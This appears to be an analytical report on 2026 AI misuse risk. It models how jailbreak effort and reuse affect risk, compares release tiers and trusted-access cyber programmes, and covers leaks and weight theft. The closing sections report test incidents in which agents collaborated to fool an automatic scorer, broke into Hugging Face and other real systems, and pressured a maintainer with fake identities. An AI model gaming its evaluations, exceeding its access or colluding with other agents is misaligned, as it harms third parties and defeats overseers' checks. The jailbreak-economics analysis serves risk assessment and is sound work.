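Clymer and colleagues built a mathematical "uplift model" to estimate how much the delays caused by safeguards reduce the risk. It covers people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. In the model, safeguards slow these people down, and some give up before they finish.

The calculation starts with the world as it would be without the AI assistant. Experts estimate how many attempts people make each year (*a*) and how much damage a successful one does (*D*). They also estimate how long people are willing to keep trying, which gives a distribution *f*(*t*) over time. Finally, they estimate *p*(*t*), the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The annual risk is

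*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries, from those who quit early to those who persist for months.

The experts then repeat the calculation for a world in which everyone has the helpful-only version. Only the success curve changes, from *p*ₙₒₙₑ to *p*ₚᵣₑ, because the assistant lets people get further in the same time. Capability tests inform the new curve. (The printed formula for the risk without AI contains *p*ₚᵣₑ, but the text clearly calls for *p*ₙₒₙₑ, so this appears to be a slip.)

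To add the safeguards, the developer needs two more quantities. *Q* is the number of hazardous requests a novice would make per day with the helpful-only version. *E*(*r*) is the total time it takes to get around the safeguards for the first *r* requests. With the helpful-only version, a novice reaches request *r* after *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same point after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, and the chance of success at that point is the same:

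*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)

The safeguards delay success, shifting the success curve to the right without lowering it. Risk falls because more people give up before they succeed. The uplift, which is the harm the release adds, is the risk with the safeguarded system minus the risk without AI.

The developer estimates *E*(*r*) by paying a red team to get a representative list of hazardous requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only version gives, so a jailbreak that degrades the answers earns less credit. When red-teamers would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds time to their score instead of banning them, because a ban would interrupt their search for jailbreaks. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

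Clymer and colleagues also had to keep the test from overstating how useful a universal jailbreak would be in practice. Their hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours, but a red-teamer with such a jailbreak could get through the whole list of test requests in an afternoon. A real novice would have to do laboratory work between questions, and experts in the example judge that more than three answers a day would not help the novice further. In the test, the developer therefore also retrains the safeguards after every three successful requests.

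The uplift model makes six simplifying assumptions:

- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly.
- The attempts don't affect one another.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Users of the safeguarded system make the same requests in the same order as they would with the helpful-only version.
- Users want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

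Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing the inputs cautiously. The fourth assumption leaves out the fear of arrest, which would make safeguards more effective than they are in the model. The last assumption fits a slow laboratory project much better than hacking, where software can use thousands of answers a day.

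If the safeguards take very long to evade, the shift formula can also put the novice's success curve below the one for a world without AI. This result assumes that the novice keeps trying to evade the safeguards, but a real person would stop using the assistant and go back to books and search engines. The risk without AI should therefore be a floor, and good safeguards can at best reduce the added risk to zero.

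### Ninety requests at three a day

A worked example shows which features of a jailbreak matter most. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Clymer and colleagues. A project needs answers to 90 hazardous requests, all of which must come from the assistant. It can use three answers a day, so it takes 30 days with the helpful-only version. The time people persist follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the chance that someone lasts at least *t* days is e^(−*t*/30).

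With no safeguards, about 37 people in 100 last the necessary 30 days. Safeguards add to that time. Counting evasion work in eight-hour days, they leave the following share of the original risk:

| What evasion takes | Total hours | Extra days | Share of unsafeguarded risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working universal jailbreak copied from someone else | About 0 | About 0 | About 100% |
| One universal jailbreak that takes 7 hours to find | 7 | 0.9 | 97% |
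| One universal jailbreak that takes 70 hours to find | 70 | 8.8 | 75% |
| 1 hour for every request | 90 | 11.3 | 69% |
| A new 7-hour jailbreak for every three requests | 210 | 26.3 | 42% |
| 4 hours for every request | 360 | 45 | 22% |

If attackers had to spend seven hours on a jailbreak only once, roughly what the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed for one system, the delay would hardly matter, and 36 in 100 would still finish. If they had to spend four hours on each request, only about 8 in 100 would finish, even though they would get their first answer sooner.

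Whether an attacker can reuse a jailbreak therefore matters more than how long the first break takes. A reusable jailbreak would have to take 360 hours to find for the safeguards to protect as well as ones that take four hours to break for every request. The developer can also get much of that protection by patching jailbreaks quickly, without making them harder to find. If each jailbreak takes seven hours to find and the developer patches it after three answers, the remaining risk falls from 97% to 42%.

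These percentages depend heavily on how long people persist. If persistence follows an exponential distribution, the share of risk left is e^(−*x*/*m*), where *x* is the number of extra days and *m* is the mean persistence in days. If people persisted for 90 days on average instead of 30, the four-hour safeguards would leave 61% of the risk rather than 22%.

The average can also hide a small committed group. If half of the people have a mean persistence of 10 days and the other half a mean of 50, the overall mean is still 30, but the four-hour safeguards now leave 37% of the risk. They deter nearly all of the impatient half, who were unlikely to finish anyway. Because nobody has good data on how long would-be attackers persist, the ranking of the rows is more reliable than the percentages.

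### When safeguards fail all at once

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the time anyone needs to evade the safeguards can fall to almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues simulated this as a worst case. In each run, novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. The researchers averaged many runs to see how the annual rate of harm changed.

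In the example, the risk exceeded the developer's limit about three months after the jailbreak appeared, because people still needed time to do the work. Someone who starts on the day of the jailbreak needs as long as a user of the helpful-only version would, while someone already halfway through needs only enough time to finish.

In the 90-request project, at four hours per request, someone with 60 answers has already spent 50 days. The last 30 answers would take another 25 days if the safeguards held, but only 10 if they failed.

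The simulation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the assistant behaves exactly like the helpful-only version once the safeguards fail, which is pessimistic if the jailbreak makes the answers worse. The second is that a person's further progress depends only on how far they have already got and which assistant is now available. The third is that the jailbreak does not change how many people try or when they start. This last assumption seems the weakest, because news of a jailbreak could attract newcomers and bring back people who had given up, and the risk would then reach the limit sooner.

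The hypothetical developer allows itself one month to notice and correct the problem, by repairing the safeguards or, if necessary, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues call that period arbitrary. It fits within the simulated three months, but someone who keeps a jailbreak private might use it for longer than that before the developer finds out.

The three-month estimate comes from one set of example inputs, and Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They say their approach is hard to apply when a few requests can cause serious harm, and leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. A hacker who needs one working attack could use a jailbreak on the day it appears, long before a response that takes a month.

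For a slow biological project, by contrast, the first universal jailbreak could come well before the risk becomes unacceptable, and the developer may be able to prevent the risk from ever reaching that level.

### Exposure under different kinds of release

Anterola and colleagues estimate risk across a whole population of attackers rather than following one person's project. They break their exposure factor, *s*, which scales the harm to the kind of release, into parts:

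*s* = *A* × *C* × *T* × *D* + *L*

*A* is attackers' access to the AI model, and *C* is how much of its capability they keep. *T* is how much work they can put through it, and *D* is the chance that the developer fails to detect them. *L* is leakage outside the permitted channels. Account bans would mainly reduce *T* and *D*, and a jailbreak that makes answers worse would reduce *C*.

The factor also varies with the attacker's skill. The dollar figures below are for cyber harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

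| Kind of release | *s* for the least skilled attackers | *s* for the most capable states | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through an interface | 1.00 | 1.00 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

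Open weights get the highest value because users can remove the safeguards. Trusted access has a low value for unskilled attackers, who would rarely pass the identity checks, but a value 90 times higher for states, which can pose as legitimate customers or work through front companies. Internal use leaves some risk from insiders and theft.

The total for public access is the sum of the added harm from ten kinds of attack. For phishing and stolen accounts, Anterola and colleagues start with 80 million attempts a year and assume that AI adds 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of these extra attempts succeed and each success does $10,000 of damage, the added harm is $19.2 billion. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 5,000 extra attempts, a 60% success rate and $4 million of damage per success, for a total of $12 billion. The 60% comes from a simulated attack on a company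 network that Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 runs.

They compare the total with $1 billion a year, a figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. The law applies that figure to a single incident, so the comparison is only a rough guide. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of its level under public access. For a limit of $500 million, they would have to reduce it to about 0.7%.

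A target of 1.5% is very hard to meet if safeguards work only by taking up attackers' time. In the 90-request example, safeguards would have to add about 127 working days, or more than 11 hours per request. If one jailbreak could be reused for every request, finding it would have to take about 1,000 hours. The two calculations concern different kinds of harm, so comparing them gives only a sense of scale. Still, the comparison suggests why limiting who gets access can reduce risk more than slowing down everyone who has it.

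The exposure factors are Anterola and colleagues' priors, or starting guesses. They call the 1.5% a target for auditors and do not claim that any existing safeguards meet it. The target also depends on their estimate of cybercrime damage without AI, and runs from about 7% down to 0.7% across that estimate's uncertainty range.

Their strongest claim is that the harm added by public access to such a model exceeds the $1 billion limit. Even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime damage, the added harm is $13.6 billion, so their other guesses would have to be nearly 14 times too high to reverse the conclusion. But they count no benefit from defenders using AI. About 73% of the harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. Cancelling three-quarters of the harm from these attacks would still leave a total of $30.7 billion, far above the limit.

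The limit also doesn't separate dangerous models from ordinary ones, which is a bigger problem for dating the crossing. On the same assumptions, a public model that never completes the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year. Mythos Preview's greater ability accounts for only $18 billion of its total. A forecaster who used this limit would date the crossing to a much weaker model that mainly helped with phishing and other common crime.

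The value for safety filters is especially uncertain. Anterola and colleagues assume that filters leave 58% of the harm on average, but in the 90-request example the figure ranged from 22% to nearly 100%, depending on how the jailbreak worked. They did not measure any real filters. To replace these guesses, an auditor would need to know how often jailbreaks succeed and how well the developer protects the weights. For trusted access, the auditor would also need to know how often identity checks admit the wrong person and how often attackers take over approved accounts.

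## Who gets a version with relaxed safeguards?

Anterola and colleagues' low exposure factor for trusted access depends on the developer knowing who its users are and being able to stop those who misuse the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up programmes on that basis in 2026, mostly for cybersecurity. A person or organisation applies, the company checks their identity and work, and approved applicants get a version that blocks or refuses fewer requests.

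| Date (2026) | Model | Programme or tier | Safeguards relaxed | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Trusted Access for Cyber, pilot | Some blocks on security work | Verified individuals, invited teams |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing | Not itemised at launch | About 50 organisations |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Top tier of Trusted Access for Cyber | Some trained refusals | A limited group, in a programme growing to thousands of people and hundreds of teams |
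| May | GPT-5.5 | Trusted Access for Cyber | Some classifier blocks | Approved defenders |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Limited preview | More of the trained refusals | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing | Cyber safeguards | Up to about 200 organisations |
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol | Government-approved preview | None announced | About 20 customers |
| July | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Pilot through CodeMender | Not published | Governments and trusted partners |
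| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | External cyber filters | Approved individuals and organisations |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | Most trained refusals as well | Those approved for advanced work |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Cyber and life-sciences access | Safeguards in the user's own field | A set of US organisations |
| October | Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Cyber Verification Program, three tiers | Depends on the tier | Security professionals who qualify |

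The counts are hard to compare. OpenAI counts people and teams, while Anthropic counts organisations, some of them as large as Microsoft.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI began offering verified users more access for cybersecurity work on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The wording of a request to find flaws in code seldom shows whether a defender or an attacker sent it. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company could reroute suspicious-looking requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) set out an alternative for people with legitimate work. Users who verified their identity could continue with higher-risk tasks, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only tier. All users were still barred from stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

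In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Individuals could verify themselves online, and companies could apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Those who went through further checks could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. The figure of thousands covers the whole programme, but OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber only to a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers.

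Around the end of April, OpenAI opened the programme to vetted government bodies at every level in the United States, from federal to local. Gold reported the change for CNN in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* but did not say how many agencies were involved.

By 7 May, OpenAI offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates them with one published flaw in web software. When a user asked for a working demonstration of an attack using the flaw, the ordinary model refused and offered defensive help. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the demonstration but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it and broke into a test server.

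OpenAI reorganised the tiers in August under Daybreak, its wider programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and is meant for most defenders. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people whose authorised work includes building exploits (working attacks on a flaw) or testing defences by attacking them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders had complained of high refusal rates across the leading models.

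OpenAI controls access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses, and legal attestations, in which users formally declare that their work is authorised. In its announcements, OpenAI explains how it admits users in much more detail than how it removes them. Users who break the terms can presumably lose access, but outsiders can't tell how quickly OpenAI acts or how many users it has removed.

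### Anthropic's small circle and its wider one

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview by invitation. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations also received access. Press reports often gave the total as 40, which seems to leave out the launch partners. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

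On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic chose the new members for what they protect, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and estimated that for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access. A week after the announcement, existing members could upgrade to Mythos 5.

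An independent researcher who didn't protect infrastructure such as power grids would have had little chance of joining Glasswing, but could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic had opened in April for its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Approval could be quick. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and whom Anthropic approved that afternoon. According to Elisity, a security company in the programme, applicants explain how they intend to use the models, and Anthropic then adjusts the restrictions for that organisation and those uses. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic also requires a government identity document and a live selfie for some features, and can ban accounts that fail the check.

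The two routes merged on 6 October. Anthropic divided the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, added Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to it, and moved Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the ordinary paid plans as eligible, so an individual subscriber can apply.

Adding Opus 5.5 matters more than its place in the product range suggests. In the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% on one cybersecurity test, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, and it also scored higher on the other cyber test. The version tested may have had fewer restrictions than the lowest tier allows. Even so, someone who dated trusted release by the Mythos name alone could miss when similar ability reached a wider group.

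### Biology

The biology programmes are younger and smaller. By September Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program developed with the US government, but it did not say how many. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to certain US organisations, and IntuitionLabs (2026), a software company's blog, described the biology programme as invitation-only. By the time of Mythos 5.2, life-science researchers could apply.

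OpenAI checks an applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply on behalf of the organisation, and requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. That requirement would make it harder for an employee of a software firm to get help with virology. OpenAI offers a separate service with fewer restrictions to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the factors considered. These checks suit biology better than cybersecurity, because serious laboratory work usually happens inside an institution that OpenAI can contact, while a capable security researcher may work alone.

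### Google's restricted models

On 21 July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which would be available only to governments and trusted partners. They would use it through CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing flaws in code, rather than as a general-purpose hacking assistant. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that Google gave no selection criteria or date for general release.

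Google also runs the Fairwind Program, introduced in its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, for selected Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Under the rules in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, member organisations do much of the supervision themselves. They may give access only to their own security, incident-response or penetration-testing staff, and they must track which employees have access and how they use it. Members may simulate authorised attacks, reverse-engineer software and analyse malware, for defence or academic research.

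### The government's list for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the US government, rather than OpenAI, decided who could use GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited the model to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, which it did not name, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Earlier that month President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a framework, described as voluntary, for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks earlier after a government directive.

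OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It also said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI conceded that combining Sol with other tools might create risks the company had not foreseen.

This was a staged release, not trusted access to a relaxed version. OpenAI described Sol as having stronger safeguards than before, and nothing suggests that the 20 customers received a more permissive copy. Sol therefore had one of the shortest customer lists of the year despite being safeguarded, while up to 200 organisations could use Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off. The number of customers with access to a model is poor evidence of how permissive the model is. By 10 August, Sol was in ordinary production with filters, and approved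 defenders could get it without them.

### What the approved versions still refuse

A version with relaxed safeguards is usually not a helpful-only version. OpenAI measured this with an internal set of requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits or getting past a login.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
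| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing Sol's external filters raised the rate by only half a point. Nearly all the resistance to these requests comes from refusal training in the weights, and OpenAI had to train a separate model to remove it. GPT-5.6-Cyber comes close to helpful-only behaviour on this test, but the test covers only one field, and a completed request may still have an incorrect answer.

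The 2.0% completion rate understates what Daybreak Blue can do. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, Sol through Daybreak Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit of 300 turns. So a model that refuses nearly every blunt request for an exploit can still build one when the task is a benchmark exercise. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Presumably the benchmark setting makes the work look authorised. If so, an approved user who presents a plausible setting could get much more from Blue than the completion rate suggests.

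GPT-5.6-Cyber had extra training, so its scores don't show exactly what Sol's own weights could do without refusals. It did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks on another test, but worse at finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were shorter. OpenAI rated both models High in cybersecurity, but below Critical. OpenAI had mainly wanted GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled. Mythos 5's scores are easier to interpret because it shares its weights with Fable 5.

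Anthropic divides the cyber activity it blocks into two categories, according to Cycode, another member of the Cyber Verification Program. Work with little or no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, stays blocked for everyone. Anthropic lifts blocks only on dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability to confirm that it is real. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, also reports that prohibited uses stay banned for all participants.

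The model itself also still refuses some requests. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as Opus 5, which is generally available. The cyber safeguards also still apply to users with biology access. A forecast that depends on a "version without safeguards" could therefore resolve differently for a Glasswing member, a vaccine researcher and an Anthropic employee with the helpful-only snapshot.

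### How access can leak

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online group gained unauthorized access to it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that the group used the contractor's access and information from an earlier leak at another company. About two weeks later they were still using the model, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

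Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It had found no evidence of impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Nobody reported that the group had copied the weights. Anthropic could still shut the group out, which it could not have done with a stolen copy. But the group used the model for two weeks, which suggests that Anthropic's monitoring had missed them.

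Many of the vetted partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it, so the first unvetted outsiders gained access only weeks after they did. The incident doesn't give a date for public misuse, because no harmful use is documented.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the firm Contrast Security, called a leak "bound to happen", since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A calculation with invented numbers shows how difficult it is to prevent every leak in a large programme, even with careful vetting. If 3,000 people each independently have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access in a year, the probability of at least one leak that year is 95%. With 300 people, it is 26%. Lindner also inferred that China must already have had the model, but this is a guess that nothing in the reported incident confirms.

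Even if the developer's contractors make no mistakes, an applicant can lie to get access, and a state can do so through a front company. Verifying a user's identity also does little to establish whether they have permission to test a particular system. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access depends on knowing who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

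An attacker can also take over an approved account. From 1 June OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive cyber models to turn on phishing-resistant account security, and from 1 September it required hardware security keys for every individual Daybreak account. In May it had allowed organisations to attest that their own login systems were phishing-resistant. A hardware key makes a stolen password nearly useless, but it doesn't prevent misuse by an approved employee or by an intruder who already controls the employee's computer.

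Resale puts another company between the developer and the user. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme in which approved security firms build OpenAI's cyber models into their own products. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives Cisco and Cloudflare as examples. OpenAI vets the firms, whose customers may then benefit from a model they could not have obtained themselves.

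How much a dishonest customer could get from a model depends on which outputs the product allows. Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, used Mythos 5 but returned only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch, and rejected requests to carry out an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. This gives customers much less access to the model than a chat window would. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, but only if the attacker can get the product to scan someone else's code.

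### Use that the developer cannot see

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no record of their prompts and answers. This protects trade secrets but leaves the developer little to examine when misuse is spread over many requests. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit zero data retention on its permissive models, especially through third-party platforms, where it may not know the user or their purpose.

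Anthropic was stricter at first. Its 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models applied on other companies' platforms as well as its own, and Anthropic promised to log every time a person looked at the stored data. Anthropic's earlier rules for the Cyber Verification Program also required members to have retention switched on, so a customer with zero retention had to set up a separate workspace with retention on.

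Anthropic then loosened the rule. In September it announced a system in which the customer stores the data on its own cloud infrastructure, automated checks still run on the data, and the customer's own staff do any human review by default. This may work well if one employee at an honest company misuses the model, but it is much weaker if the company itself is a front. Until the system is ready, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have zero retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2. For those members, Anthropic relies more on its initial vetting and on checks made while the model is answering.

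### Should access be wide or narrow?

OpenAI argues that defenders everywhere need these models before attackers get comparable ones. In April, it wrote that it does not think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wants to use objective criteria that it can increasingly automate. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that help should reach beyond the largest and richest companies. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company later committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and volunteers who maintain open-source software.

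The better argument for Anthropic's small circle is that repairs lag behind discoveries, though Anthropic begins its case with the danger of the model. Glasswing's first 50 or so members found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing them is now the bottleneck. More people searching would add to the backlog. OpenAI's figures from its own open-source work show a similar backlog, with 1,885 possible flaws, 661 patches and 458 patches accepted by the software's maintainers. Some of the findings will turn out to be false or trivial, so the real backlog is smaller than the difference between those numbers.

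The repair argument applies best to widely shared software. A town's water company has its own badly configured systems, which no Glasswing member will scan. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Sharing the model with a small group was therefore a way to use a temporary lead, which gave Anthropic reason both to hurry and to be careful.

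The timing was still odd. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release at this level and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released Fable 5 with safeguards it called strong enough. Perhaps the last tests finished that week, or the work was already nearly done when Anthropic published the 2 June post. Outsiders who took that post as a forecast would have expected a much longer restricted period.

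Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", which implies that Anthropic exaggerated the need for restriction. Lindner, by contrast, complained that even 40 companies were too many to keep the model contained. OpenAI drew criticism too when it limited its own cyber model in late April. TechCrunch's headline, quoted in AppSec Santa, began "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos". Lindner's argument about numbers applies even more strongly to a programme with thousands of individual members.

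Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) criticizes both companies on the grounds that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security industry and the developers now help decide who has it. OpenAI would reduce that power if it published its objective criteria in enough detail for a rejected applicant to contest the decision. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind. The list for GPT-5.6 Sol took the decision away from OpenAI, but the names were not published, so a rejected firm had even less basis for contesting the decision.

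OpenAI and Anthropic differ less in their practices than in their arguments, since both relax safeguards slightly for many people and much further for a few. OpenAI's wide tier keeps most of the model's trained refusals, and a smaller group gets its most permissive models. Anthropic ran a program for a small group using Mythos and another with open applications for Opus and Sonnet, then merged the two in October.

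A leak from the more widely available tier is more likely but usually gives an attacker less. As the general models improve, such a leak gives an attacker more. OpenAI supported its Critical declaration for GPT-6 Astra with results from Daybreak Blue, the tier it recommends to most defenders.

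## Can a version that was never released cause harm?

A developer that doesn't release a model still stores its weights, lets some staff use it and runs it in tests. A thief could copy the weights, an insider could misuse the model, and an agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself) could act outside its test. In 2026, agents in tests broke into real organisations, so it is no longer safe to assume an unreleased version is harmless.

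### Theft of the weights

Anthropic has published its view that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic says it maintains ASL-3 security, the standard it first applied to Claude Opus 4, so by its own estimate that standard may not keep out such a state.

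Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, so a thief who copied either would have both and could fine-tune away most of the refusals, as with an open-weight model. Bowen and colleagues warn that the danger is greatest at organisations that keep helpful-only weights for research, since whoever steals those weights can skip the fine-tuning.

Anthropic's warning depends on a state trying to steal the model. The company does not believe that such states are making this a priority, or that the risk of theft is higher than for other models on the market. Even if theft is no more likely, losing Mythos 5 could do more harm than losing a weaker model, because Anthropic places it just short of CB-2. Anthropic rates the overall risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low but higher than for any of its earlier models.

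A developer may not always know where every copy of a model's weights is. After the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work on the family of internal models involved and locked down their weights. It then found another snapshot from the same family, which it had overlooked in its urgent search, and shut it down on 29 July.

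### Misuse by insiders

Employees, contractors and outside testers may have legitimate access to an unsafeguarded version, so they can misuse it without stealing anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, is a trusted testing partner and can turn off developers' cyber classifiers. The group that reached Mythos Preview in April did so through a contractor who had this kind of access.

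Insiders may also face less monitoring than customers. Anthropic ran its cyber tests without the monitoring it normally uses against misuse, and in late July it discovered breaches dating back to April. An employee who deliberately misused the same set-up might have gone unnoticed for just as long. However, Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and once it began looking, it found all three breaches by the next day. An insider who expected such a review would have more reason to avoid misusing the model than an outsider with a stolen copy.

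Anterola and colleagues' very low estimate of cyber harm from internal use covers only harm from people who get hold of a model and misuse it, not from an agent that attacks a real target without being told to.

### What was running in the 2026 tests

The intrusion into Hugging Face began during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of it to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. That model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some other private data.

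Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined more than a thousand transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and did not check the company's own report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so readers can learn little from their findings about the earlier warning signs.

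Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of one organisation's production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and an internal research model compromised a third organisation's application. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

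Irregular, which hosted those tests, found a similar case in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) did not identify the model and said only that the safeguards were reduced.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

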